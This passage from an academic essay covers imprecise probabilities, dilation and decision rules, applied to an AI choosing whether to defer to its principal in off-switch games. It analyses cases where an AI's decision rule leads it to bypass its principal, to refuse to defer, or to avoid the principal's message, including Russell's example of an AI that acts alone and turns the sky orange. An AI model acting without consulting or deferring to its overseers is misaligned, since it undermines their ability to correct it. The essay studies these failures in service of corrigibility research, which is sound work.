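Even if the wide belief can be defended against reflection, it still seems strange. Hart and Titelbaum (2015) suggest, as the encyclopedia reports, that it seems strange because it comes from learning an "if and only if" statement, which is unintuitive even with precise beliefs. Take two unrelated events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. Learning that either both happened or neither did raises the probability of the less likely one from 0.3 to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Few people would guess that figure. If intuition is unreliable here, White can't rely much on the intuition that Mark should still give heads a probability of 1/2.

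This diagnosis fits White's coin well but does not cover every case. In Walley's example of two linked tosses, the onlooker learns only how the first toss landed, not an "if and only if" statement, yet the probability of heads on the second toss still widens to the whole range. The diagnosis also does not answer the reflection objection, which doesn't rest on intuitions about heads.

Bradley and Steele (2014) examine two ways to prevent dilation: restricting the credal sets that an agent may have, and changing how the agent updates them. In White's case, a restriction would have to forbid Mark from combining a precise belief about the coin with an imprecise one about p. He could give up the precise belief, but he knows that the coin is fair. He could instead give up the imprecise one, but that is what White wanted. So restricting credal sets does little to help a defender of imprecise beliefs.

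The philosopher Sarah Moss looks for an answer in constraints on the set as a whole. Most rules for imprecise beliefs apply to each member separately, such as the rule that each must obey the laws of probability. A constraint on the whole set might require that, for someone who has no idea about p, the set include some members on which p is likely and others on which it is unlikely, which no single member could satisfy. Moss uses constraints of this general kind to address both belief inertia and violations of reflection.

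In White's case, a constraint of this kind could require Mark to keep heads at 1/2. But once he has seen "p" facing up, heads and p must have the same probability in every member of the set, so p would also have to become 1/2. The same would happen if "not p" faced up. Mark would go from complete ignorance about p to even odds by watching a coin toss that reveals nothing about it. A whole-set constraint can stop the widening, but it still means rejecting one of Topey's five claims, and its defenders would need an independent reason for rejecting that particular claim.

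### An independence the model does not contain

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most striking examples seem mysterious because people assume an independence that isn't in the model. The toss is independent of p in every member of Mark's set. It is tempting to infer that the side facing up is also independent of heads. But for a member that gives p probability x, the measure of dependence used earlier comes to

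d = P(heads and "p" up) − P(heads) × P("p" up) = ½x − ¼,

which is zero only if x is 1/2. Anyone who insists that the two are independent in every member has assumed, without saying so, that every member gives p a probability of 1/2.

Mark's belief about heads widens in White's version because Jack writes the true statement on the heads side. If Jack instead wrote the labels at random, the label facing up would be independent of whether the coin landed heads, whatever the probability of p. Mark's probability for heads would then stay at 1/2.

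Pedersen and Wheeler add that "independent" has several meanings when beliefs are imprecise. Two events are *completely independent* if they are independent under every probability function in the credal set. One event is *irrelevant* to another if learning whether it happened leaves the other's probability interval unchanged. These conditions are equivalent when beliefs are precise, but with a credal set, the interval can stay the same even when the relationship between the events differs across the functions. One event can also be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true.

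One example is a thick coin that lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer reports "black" or "white" correctly, but calls an edge either colour for unknown reasons. The probability of hearing "black" is therefore between 0.3 and 0.7. The same range applies to the second toss after the listener has heard the first report. But the announcer may be choosing the second colour to match the first, so the two reports need not be independent.

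With these distinctions, Pedersen and Wheeler consider White and Joyce each partly right. The side facing up and heads are dependent, as Joyce says, but Mark can consistently judge the side facing up to be irrelevant to heads, as White says. An agent who knows of such an irrelevance should build it into the credal set. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation *improper* when the set leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related, and *proper* when the set represents that knowledge correctly. On this view, Walley's linked tosses are a proper case, and the onlooker should let the belief widen because they have no idea how the second toss depends on the first.

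Pedersen and Wheeler's compromise keeps heads at 1/2 after Mark sees the result and lets a report of heads widen his belief about which side faces up, but it does so by constructing the probabilities differently for the two questions. Mark therefore can't get both answers by conditioning one fixed set of probabilities. After the toss, he also knows that heads and p are either both true or both false, which makes it hard to justify a precise belief about one and an imprecise belief about the other.

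They use a betting game to argue for keeping 1/2. The game replaces p with a second coin of unknown bias. Mark tosses his fair coin, an opponent tosses the other, and Mark guesses how his own coin landed. He wins one euro if he is right and loses one if he is wrong, but only when the two coins match. If he always guesses heads, an opponent who knows this can use a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Then 80% of the matches will be tails, and Mark will lose an average of 60 cents per match. If he instead tosses another fair coin to choose his guess, his expected loss is zero whatever the bias of the opponent's coin.

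Random guessing protects Mark here, and a belief of 1/2 doesn't require him to guess randomly. Someone who believes that heads and tails are equally likely expects the same result from always guessing heads as from guessing at random. With a belief that covers the whole range, however, the worst-case rule favours random guessing, because its worst expected result is 0 and the worst for either fixed guess is −1. Pedersen and Wheeler also acknowledge that treating the first toss as irrelevant would avoid an expected loss in Walley's example, where they think the belief should widen. So the game shows that Mark can bet safely, but it can't show which belief he should have.

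### Other ways to update

An agent could also avoid dilation by not conditioning every probability function in its set on the new evidence. The simplest way is to keep the old belief. The philosopher Henry Kyburg would have the agent use the most precise estimate available. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed a test of whether updating a given belief on a given piece of evidence is worthwhile in expectation. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this test relies on probabilities about probabilities, which are hard to interpret.

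Keeping old beliefs can go wrong when the agent has learned that two claims are equivalent. Suppose Mark's probability for p is between 0.6 and 0.9, and he leaves his beliefs about both p and heads unchanged after seeing "p" face up. He would sell a ticket that pays 100 on heads for 51 and buy one that pays 100 on p for 59. The two tickets now pay out in the same circumstances, so he is certain to lose 8.

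Several other rules change how the agent uses the set. Gong and Meng (2021) compare ordinary conditioning with two of them, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Their upper and lower bounds are

Dempster's rule: upper(A given E) = upper(A and E) ÷ upper(E)

Geometric rule: lower(A given E) = lower(A and E) ÷ lower(E).

For each rule, the other bound is 1 minus the formula's value for "not A". Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members that gave the observation its highest probability, and conditions them on it. Proxy updating, proposed by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, takes the parts of the agent's belief that don't favour one possible observation over another and divides their weight among those observations before conditioning.

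The three prisoners problem gives a simple comparison. Prisoner A's chance of being paroled starts at exactly 1/3. The table shows A's chance after the guard answers, which is the same whichever name the guard gives.

| Rule | A's chance of parole |
|---|---|
| Conditioning every member | 0 to 1/2 |
| Keeping the old belief | 1/3 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0 |
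| Proxy updating | 1/3 |

Dempster's rule avoids dilation but introduces a worse fault. A should be willing to sell a ticket that pays 100 on A's parole for 34 before the guard answers, and to buy it back for 49 afterwards. A loses 15 whichever name the guard gives and whoever is paroled, and could have foreseen this. Philosophers and statisticians call this a *sure loss*. Maximum-likelihood updating leads to the same loss. Under the geometric rule, A is willing to buy the ticket for 33 beforehand and sell it for 1 afterwards, losing 32.

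Conditioning every member of the set avoids these losses. After the guard's answer, A will pay nothing for the ticket and will not sell it for less than 50, so no one can profit from A's change of mind. Keeping the old belief and proxy updating also avoid a sure loss here. They give the same answer as the member in which a guard who could name either prisoner chooses at random. That assumption may be sensible, but A has no evidence for it.

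These rules do not do much better on White's coin. Dempster's rule represents Mark's beliefs by giving half the weight to heads, half to tails and none specifically to p or not-p. Once Mark sees "p" face up, heads goes with p and tails with not-p, so heads stays at 1/2 and p becomes exactly 1/2. Proxy updating gives the same result. Both rules keep heads fixed by making the probability of p precise whichever side lands face up, and reflection forbids this just as it forbids dilation. The other two rules, maximum-likelihood updating and the geometric rule, don't prevent the widening if the toss is independent of p in every member of the set. Every member then gives "p" facing up a probability of 1/2, so maximum-likelihood updating drops none of them. The geometric rule divides by the same 1/2 throughout and gives the same interval as ordinary conditioning.

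The case against dilation would be stronger if some rule avoided it without drawbacks, but each of these rules either fails to prevent it or adds information the agent doesn't have.

### Information about ignorance, or a fault in the representation

The dispute affects how an AI should treat a widened belief about its principal. If White is right, the AI made its mistake before any message arrived, by using an interval for the relay's accuracy. Since it had no evidence favoring a reliable relay over a misleading one, it should have given them even odds, and a "yes" would have left q at 1/2. Any extra caution from the widened interval would then result from how the AI's designers represented its beliefs.

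On Joyce's view, the widened interval is accurate because the AI has received a message and does not know which way to read it. More messages through the same relay will not help, but finding out how the intermediary phrased the question might. If the AI later learns that the relay is right 80% of the time, it can go straight to q = 0.8 provided it conditioned every member on the "yes", but not if it discarded the message to keep q at 1/2.

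According to Pedersen and Wheeler, whether the AI should let its beliefs widen depends on what it knows. If its designers have tested the relay and found that its messages are unrelated to what the principal wants, but the credal set doesn't include that finding, the widening is a fault in the model. If the designers don't know whether the two are related, the widening correctly signals that they may be.

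The warning is about the link, not about how much evidence the AI has. The encyclopedia points out that Mark's initial 1/2 was precise because the set-up was symmetric, not because he had a lot of evidence. Likewise, the AI in the relay case has more information after the message than before, although its interval is wider. A designer who used the interval's width to measure how much the AI knows about its principal would wrongly conclude that the message had left it knowing less.

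The strongest arguments favour treating dilation as information, provided that the agent's set of probability functions reflects what it knows. Every function in the set obeys the averaging rule that makes reflection plausible, and conditioning on the message keeps it available for later use. These arguments support only the belief. They do not show that an agent that holds it will act well, and some decision rules would have the agent pay to avoid the message.

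## When an agent with imprecise beliefs would rather not learn

An agent that expects a message to widen its beliefs may prefer not to receive it, even if widening them is the right response. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) illustrate this with a medical case. A physician tells a patient that the probability of a fatal disease is 1/2 and plans a blood test for the next day. Whatever the test shows, the physician's probability will then cover the whole range from 0 to 1. They ask whether the patient should allow the test, and whether it would be rational to pay to have it cancelled.

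With precise beliefs the answer to the second question is no, by a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

### Good's theorem

Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The agent can choose among some options now, or it can first observe one of several possible results, e, and then choose among the same options. An option's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after the various results, so the two courses are worth

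choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × E[U(a) given e]

learning first: Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) given e].

Let a\* be the best option now. It will still be available after any result, so the best option then will be at least as good as a\*. Averaged over the results, learning first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth more if some result with positive probability would make another option better than a\*.

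To see this in the running example, let the plan be worth +2 if the principal wants it and −1 if not. Acting is then worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, so acting is better than doing nothing when q is above 1/3. At q = 1/2, acting is worth 0.5. Suppose the AI first runs a test that is 90% accurate. A positive result raises q to 0.9 and makes acting worth 1.7. A negative result lowers q to 0.1, and the AI drops the plan. Each result has a probability of 1/2, so testing first is worth 0.85.

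The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent has a single probability function and maximises expected utility.
- It updates by conditioning and is certain that it will. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.
- The evidence is free, which means that getting it costs nothing and leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk. Learning who did it would spoil the book, so that information isn't free in Good's sense.
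- Making the observation doesn't affect the facts on which the payoffs depend.

As with variance, the guarantee covers only the average. In the example, a negative result takes the AI's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.

Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out to Good that dilation is a problem for this argument, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld recount. Good replied in a 1974 article, *A little learning can be dangerous*.

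### Paying not to hear the message

Suppose the AI can hear from its principal only through the relay, whose accuracy r is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If it acts without hearing the message, its expected payoff is 0.5 under every member of its credal set. After either message, q lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected payoff from acting ranges from −0.4 to 1.4. An AI that follows the worst-case rule then does nothing, for a payoff of 0. If it foresees this choice, it would accept any loss in expected payoff smaller than 0.5 to avoid hearing the message.

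Good's proof fails here because it uses the same probability function to weigh the results beforehand and to choose afterwards. The theorem still holds for each member separately. With r = 0.8, the best policy is to act after a "yes" and drop the plan after a "no", which is worth 0.7. With r = 0.2, the reverse policy is best and is also worth 0.7. But the worst-case rule uses the member with r = 0.2 after a "yes" and the member with r = 0.8 after a "no", so the AI does nothing in both cases, which is not the best policy under any single member.

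Dilation does no harm if it doesn't change the decision. If r were between 0.4 and 0.6, either message would widen q to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Acting would still be worth at least 0.2, so the AI would act as before and would have no reason to avoid the message.

The AI may also give up some value to avoid a message that doesn't dilate its belief about the plan. Suppose r is between 0.6 and 0.9. The AI acts after a "yes", but after a "no" q lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so under the worst-case rule it does nothing. If r is actually 0.6, dropping the plan after a "no" is a mistake, and hearing the message is worth only 0.4. The AI would therefore give up as much as 0.1 to avoid it. If r were between 0.7 and 0.9, hearing the message would be worth at least 0.55, and the AI would give up as much as 0.05 to hear it. The AI's choice depends on whether the least accurate relay it considers possible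 is still good enough to act on.

Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann found dilation in an expert system and, according to Wasserman and Seidenfeld, suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

### The plan made beforehand and the choice made afterwards

The AI could also apply the worst-case rule to complete plans before it hears anything. Four of these plans don't involve tossing a coin.

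| Plan | Value if r = 0.2 | Value if r = 0.5 | Value if r = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act whatever the message | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Act only after "yes" | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Act only after "no" | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing whatever the message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan by this standard is to act regardless of the message. Once the message arrives, though, the AI's best choice by the same standard is to do nothing. Decision theorists call this kind of conflict time inconsistency. It can't arise for an agent that has a single probability function and updates it by conditioning, because the agent's best plan consists of the best choice after each result.

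Wasserman and Seidenfeld describe the conflict as a violation of a principle about bets. If a bet would be unacceptable after every possible result, even with some fixed bonus added, it should be unacceptable now. Whenever dilation occurs, some bet violates this principle. In the present example, acting on the plan is such a bet. The AI accepts it now without any bonus, but after either message its worst case would be −0.1 even with a bonus of 0.3. Under the mirror-image principle, a bet that would be acceptable by a margin after every result should be acceptable now. Wasserman and Seidenfeld find it curious that Walley condemned violations of the mirror-image principle but not of the first one. Wasserman considered both violations unacceptable.

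In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) favor the plan made beforehand. In their example, a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that this can be the best policy by the worst-case standard. The proof assumes that the credal set contains every possible link between address and disease, and that the payoff depends only on the disease and the treatment.

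A treatment chosen without the address has the same expected payoff under every member, because all the members agree about how common each disease is. Under one member, the address is irrelevant, so no policy can do better there than the best such treatment. Therefore no policy can have a better worst case than that treatment.

Suppose 10% of patients with these symptoms have tuberculosis, and the doctor only wants to name the right disease. A doctor who ignores the address and always says "flu" is wrong 10% of the time. If the doctor instead conditions every probability distribution in the set on the address, the probability of tuberculosis widens from 10% to the whole range from 0 to 1. A doctor following the worst-case rule would then toss a coin and be wrong half the time.

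Grünwald and Halpern add that a doctor who ignores the address can't be overconfident, since the error rate is 10% whatever the link. This advantage can disappear if the harm from a mistake depends on the address. Ignoring the address may also discard useful information if the doctor knows something about the link. If the doctor knows the link fully, they should condition on the address.

An agent with a precise prior can still do worse by using information than by ignoring it, if its expected loss is calculated from the true probabilities instead of its own. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, an agent predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Its loss is 1.4 if it wrongly predicts the first and 1 if it wrongly predicts the second. The agent also sees an irrelevant feature. With a uniform prior over the possible links between the feature and the outcome, and only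 four past cases to learn from, it predicts the first outcome about 35% of the time, and its expected loss is about 14% higher than if it had ignored the feature. But if the feature had predicted the outcome perfectly, ignoring it would have added 0.5 to the expected loss per prediction, a much larger increase.

Seidenfeld, by contrast, thinks an agent's willingness to pay to avoid learning counts against applying the worst-case rule one step at a time. He sees the gap between the agent's plan and its later choice as a problem for worst-case reasoning in general. The statistician Thomas Augustin thinks there are sound arguments for both ways of applying the rule.

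An agent can remove the conflict by choosing the best plan in advance and keeping to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Hearing the message then can't lower the worst case of the agent's best plan, because the agent could plan to ignore it. The resolute AI acts no matter what it hears, earns an expected 0.5 under every member, and has no reason to pay.

After hearing the message, the AI has to carry out a plan that might now be worth −0.4, although doing nothing is safe. If it would reconsider at that point, the plan is not really available, and giving up some value to avoid the message makes sense again. Designers could perhaps commit the AI to a policy before it hears anything, but the AI would have to follow that policy even if it later judged another option better.

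### Permission to refuse free evidence

Bradley and Steele assume that an agent can't bind itself in this way. They defend *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what it will choose later and treats that choice as a fact about the world. Their example is Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board. He knows he would jump, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

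Bradley and Steele start from three claims that seem plausible but conflict:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- Imprecise beliefs can be rational.
- Every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

The worst-case rule clearly supports the third claim, because it can *require* the payment. Bradley and Steele show this with a problem much like an earlier one in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

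Maximality gives a milder answer. After either message, the AI may act or do nothing, since neither option is better under every member. It therefore can't predict its own choice, so the value of hearing the message is uncertain even under a single member. Bradley and Steele therefore keep every value that the permitted choices could produce. For the member with r = 0.8, these are 0.7, 0.5, 0 and −0.2, the four values in that column of the table. One course of action rules out another only if, under every member, its lowest value is above the other's highest.

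If avoiding the message lowers the payoff by 0.1, not hearing it is worth 0.4. That lies between −0.2 and 0.7, so the AI may either hear the message or accept that loss to avoid it.

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits an agent to accept free evidence. For any member of the credal set, the options that are best under that member after each result are among those the agent may choose, so one possible value of learning is the value of choosing them. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high under that member as the value of choosing now. Maximality therefore can't rule out learning in favor of choosing now. The same argument works for E-admissibility.

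They resolve the conflict by weakening the first claim so that rationality may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require it to.

This guarantee is of little help in predicting what an AI will do. In the example, maximality would even permit the AI to give up 0.6 to avoid the message. That is more than the plan is worth and leaves an expected payoff of −0.1, which is still higher than the −0.2 that hearing the message might bring. If the AI uses the worst-case rule to choose among the permitted options, it will do nothing after either message, and the rule will again require it to give up some payoff to avoid hearing one.

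Bradley and Steele think that no rule can do better, because a theory of imprecise belief has to give up one of two standard axioms. *Ordering* requires that the agent can rank any two options. *Independence* requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C, when the chance of C is the same in both.

The worst-case rule keeps ordering and gives up independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. If it waited to see the lottery's result and C didn't come up, it would choose A. Beforehand, it prefers the lottery with B, so it would pay to choose B before learning the result. Bradley and Steele cite a theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton as evidence that theories that keep ordering can't avoid this problem. Maximality and E-admissibility give up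 ordering instead, so they leave some options unranked.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made this sort of objection in a 2009 critique of research on ambiguity aversion. Bradley and Steele, who view imprecise beliefs more favourably, reply that there are compelling reasons to hold them, so abandoning them should be a last resort. The strength of that reply depends on whether it is acceptable for an AI to be allowed, but not required, to refuse free evidence, since the alternative is to give it a precise prior that its evidence may not support.

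### Deferring to a better-informed self

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) looks for a sense of valuing evidence that applies to agents with imprecise beliefs and doesn't depend on how they make a series of choices. The idea is that an agent values evidence if it treats its later, better-informed self as an expert.

Molinari states what this means in terms of gambles. A gamble is *desirable* to an agent if it has a positive expected payoff under every member of the agent's credal set. There are two principles:

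- *Strong Total Trust*: supposing that the expert finds a gamble desirable, the agent finds it desirable too.
- *Weak Total Trust*: supposing that the expert finds a gamble desirable, the agent does not find it desirable to take the opposite side.

Molinari proves that any agent that conditions every member trusts its informed self in the strong sense, and therefore in the weak sense as well. Consider all the results after which the informed self would find some gamble desirable. After each of them, the gamble has a positive expected payoff under every member. Its average over those results is therefore positive under every member too, so the agent already finds the gamble desirable on the supposition that one of them occurs. (The proof assumes a finite number of possibilities, to each of which every member gives some positive probability.)

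Unlike the reflection principle behind White's objection, Molinari's principles are compatible with dilation. They require the agent to agree with its informed self only about gambles that the informed self would definitely accept, and dilation leaves fewer of those.

The principles can also be read as claims about choices between two options. Suppose a sealed box contains whichever option the agent's informed self strictly prefers, or a default option if it has no strict preference. Under Strong Total Trust, the agent prefers the box to the default whenever the two might differ. Under Weak Total Trust, it never strictly prefers the default to the box.

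Suppose the relay's accuracy is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the default is to act. After a "no", the informed AI strictly prefers to do nothing, so the box improves on the default. It is worth at least 0.55, while acting without the message is worth 0.5. If the accuracy is instead between 0.2 and 0.8, the informed AI has no strict preference after either message. The box then always contains the default, and the AI satisfies both principles without learning anything useful from its informed self.

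This is why an agent can satisfy the principles and still pay to avoid evidence. In the sealed-box case, the default stays in place if the informed self is undecided, but in the actual choice the agent must use a decision rule, and the worst-case rule has it do nothing instead of acting. Molinari accepts that paying to avoid free evidence remains permissible, and that people who favour the worst-case rule may find this notion of desirability inadequate.

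The sealed-box results cover only choices between two options. When there are more options, two credal sets that make the same gambles desirable can still permit different choices under E-admissibility. So an agent that trusts its informed self may still not want that self to choose from a longer list.

Molinari compares these principles with a stricter one called Identity Reflection, which says that if the agent supposes that the expert has a particular credal set, the agent should have the same set. Agents that condition every member of their credal set also satisfy this principle when the expert is their informed self, even in cases of dilation. But the principle rules out deferring to an expert who has doubts about being the expert.

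Molinari's example has three scientists and three possible states of the world. Each scientist gives a different state a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and a listener wants to defer to whichever scientist is most accurate. If the listener learns that the most accurate scientist gives the first state 0.8, they should be certain that the first state is the true one, but Identity Reflection requires them to give it a probability of 0.8. Strong and Weak Total Trust avoid this contradiction and allow the listener to defer to the most accurate scientist by starting with a weighted average of the three scientists' probabilities.

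## The off-switch game played with a set of probabilities

Letting a principal decide differs from hearing a message because the decision takes effect however the AI interprets it. An AI that would accept a loss to avoid an ambiguous message may therefore still benefit from deferring, and the running example shows when.

### A principal who decides correctly

Suppose the principal always decides correctly and asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If a member of the credal set gives the plan probability q, then deferring is worth q under that member, as in the precise version of the game. This is 1 − q more than acting alone and q more than doing nothing.

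When the relayed message widens q from exactly 0.5 to 0.2–0.8, deferring is still the best option for every member of the set and under all three decision rules. But the smallest advantage of deferring across the set falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the AI knows so little about the relay that q widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, the smallest advantage is zero, because deferring ties with acting at q = 1 and with doing nothing at q = 0. E-admissibility and maximality then permit all three options, while the worst-case rule permits only deferring and doing nothing. An AI with a precise q of 0.99 still has an incentive of 0.01 to defer, so by this measure a completely uncertain AI has less reason to defer than one that is almost sure.

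This smallest advantage is the lesser of the plan's lower probability and 1 minus its upper probability. Dilation reduces both, so it always lowers the smallest advantage.

| Belief that the plan is wanted | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Smallest advantage of deferring | Highest cost of asking the worst-case rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2–0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
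| 0–1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.69–0.97 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.38 to 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is more encouraging. Deferring and acting both do worst under the lowest q in the set, so an AI that follows the worst-case rule chooses as a precise AI with that q would. An AI at q = 0.9 would give up as much as 0.1 in payoff to ask the principal. After the relayed message widens its belief to 0.69–0.97, it would give up as much as 0.31. Dilation can therefore strengthen the reason to defer in an AI that was leaning towards acting, where that reason had been fading, but it weakens the reason in an AI that started at even odds or below.

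If asking the principal has no downside and the principal always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than acting without asking, whatever the principal wants. Widening the AI's set of probabilities doesn't change this.

### When asking has a cost

Freedman and Gleave make a related point in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). A robot that already knows what the human wants gains nothing by proposing its plan, so it is indifferent between proposing and acting as long as proposing has no downside. If there were any downside, the robot would prefer to act without asking.

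Let asking cost 0.3. At q = 0.5, asking is worth 0.2 and the other two options are worth 0, so the AI asks. After the relayed message, the three options are worth

asking: q − 0.3, from −0.1 to 0.5

acting: 2q − 1, from −0.6 to 0.6

doing nothing: 0.

Under the worst-case rule, the AI now does nothing, so a message it could not interpret has stopped it from consulting its principal. E-admissibility permits all three options, because each is best for some probabilities in the set: doing nothing below 0.3, asking between 0.3 and 0.7, and acting above 0.7. Maximality also permits all three.

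The same message and cost have the opposite effect on an AI that starts at q = 0.9. Before the message, it acts without asking, since acting is worth 0.8 and asking only 0.6. Afterwards, its lowest q is about 0.69. At that value, asking is worth 0.392 and acting 0.385, so under the worst-case rule it now asks.

So dilation moves an AI that follows this rule away from acting alone. An AI that started out confident may go from acting to asking, and one that started out doubtful may go from asking to doing nothing. Doing nothing here loses only the value of the plan, but it would do more harm if the AI were halfway through a job that somebody needed finished.

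### When the principal's own answer is ambiguous

So far the relay was hard to interpret and the principal was reliable. Now suppose that the AI's belief about the plan is exactly q = 1/2 and the principal's approval or veto is itself right with a probability s between 0.2 and 0.8. If the AI defers, a wanted plan goes ahead with probability s and an unwanted one with probability 1 − s. Deferring is therefore worth

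½s − ½(1 − s) = s − ½,

which runs from −0.3 to 0.3. Acting and doing nothing are both worth 0 under every member. The worst-case rule rejects deferring and is indifferent between the other two. If q were 0.55 instead, acting would be worth 0.1 and the AI would go ahead without asking. The caution built into the rule gives no protection here, because the risk it guards against is the principal.

E-admissibility still permits deferring, since the members with s above 1/2 favour it. It permits acting and doing nothing as well.

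Versions of this problem that use single probabilities have a longer history. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the robot any single probability distribution over the human's wishes and errors, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to the probability that the human prefers the action and the probability that the human decides rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. None of these results requires the AI to lack a single probability for how reliable the human is.

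These calculations suggest that dilation helps when it comes from another source and harms when it comes from the principal's own signal. The second claim holds up well in this model. If the AI has a precise q, the principal's verdict can dilate it only when the possible accuracies lie on both sides of ½. Some member of the set then puts the principal's accuracy below ½. Under that member, deferring is worth less than q − ½, and the better of acting and doing nothing is always worth at least that much. An AI using the worst-case rule therefore never defers to a principal whose verdict would dilate its belief.

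The harm can also occur without dilation. Suppose the AI is at q = 0.7 and the principal's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9. At every accuracy in that range, approval counts in favour of the plan, so neither verdict dilates q. But the AI values deferring by the lowest accuracy in the set, which makes it worth 0.3. Acting is worth 0.4, so the AI acts alone. A precise AI that put the principal's accuracy at 0.75 would have deferred, because deferring would then be worth 0.45.

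The first half of the lesson is less secure, as the two costly-asking examples showed. It holds for an AI that was inclined to act. The hotel booking that Neth discusses shows both halves. Robbie thinks the booking's value to Harriet lies between −10 and 90. If Harriet's answer has an error rate of e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e and booking outright is worth 40, so asking is better only when e is below the threshold of about 1.2%. If Robbie puts e at 1%, he asks. If he knows only that e is between 0 and 5%, asking is worth 38.45 at worst, so under the worst-case rule he books.

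Suppose a confusing remark from somebody else also leaves Robbie unsure whether the range is −10 to 90 or the less favourable −40 to 60. On the less favourable range, with a 5% error rate, asking is worth 16.7 and booking is worth 10. Under the worst-case rule, he therefore goes back to asking. The added ambiguity about the hotel has restored the reason to consult Harriet that ambiguity about her answer had removed.

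An AI can also fail to be correctable because it reads a clear signal too literally. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. For one shape, the next block must go beside the stack. For the other, one block must go beside the stack and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes the person simply builds, choosing at random between equally good moves.

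If the person wants the first shape and places a block at the side, the robot's probability for that shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below 1/2 if b was below 1/3. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore finish that shape whichever block the person places. The robot can avoid this mistake by assuming that the person chooses moves to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed the block on top, where it could not be misread, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of such games the person can then convey any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start.

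This robot has precise beliefs, but the remedy would work as well for one with a credal set. If b ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, the literal reading would change the range to about 0.18 to 0.75, while the cooperative reading would settle the question. Here, an agreed way of reading the principal improves correctability more than widening the prior by any amount.

### Learning from the principal without deferring

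Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened the value of deferring to the value of information. Neth objects that the two can differ, because deferring commits Robbie to carrying out Harriet's answer, while learning her answer leaves him free to overrule it. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68 and booking outright is worth 40. Hearing the answer first and then choosing is also worth 40, because Robbie would book even if Harriet said no. He meets every condition of Good's theorem and would never object to hearing her answer, but he does not defer.

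The comparison can be even less favourable when beliefs are imprecise. Suppose q is 0.55 and the principal's accuracy lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Acting outright is worth 0.1. If the AI hears the verdict and then chooses for itself, either verdict widens q to a range of about 0.23 to 0.83, so under the worst-case rule it does nothing and gets 0. Deferring is worth −0.25 at worst. The AI therefore prefers acting outright to either deferring or hearing the verdict first.

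Neth gives other reasons why an AI might not value learning. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Conditioning is also hard to compute. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and with continuous quantities no algorithm can always do it exactly. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will condition on the evidence, but a real AI would have to approximate, so it could not be certain of this.

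Neth accepts that an AI with a reasonable prior should not defer to a principal who is likely to be mistaken, but points out that the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If principals can send misleading signals, whether the AI defers depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to specify. In Neth's example, adapted from Russell, an AI is confident enough in its plan to stop climate change that it proceeds without asking, and the plan turns the sky permanently orange.

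A credal set reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. The designers no longer have to choose a single error rate for the principal, but they still have to choose the highest rate the set allows, and under the worst-case rule that rate determines whether the AI asks. If they set it too high, the AI ignores a competent principal, and if they set it at zero, the AI follows even a principal who often errs, such as a toddler.

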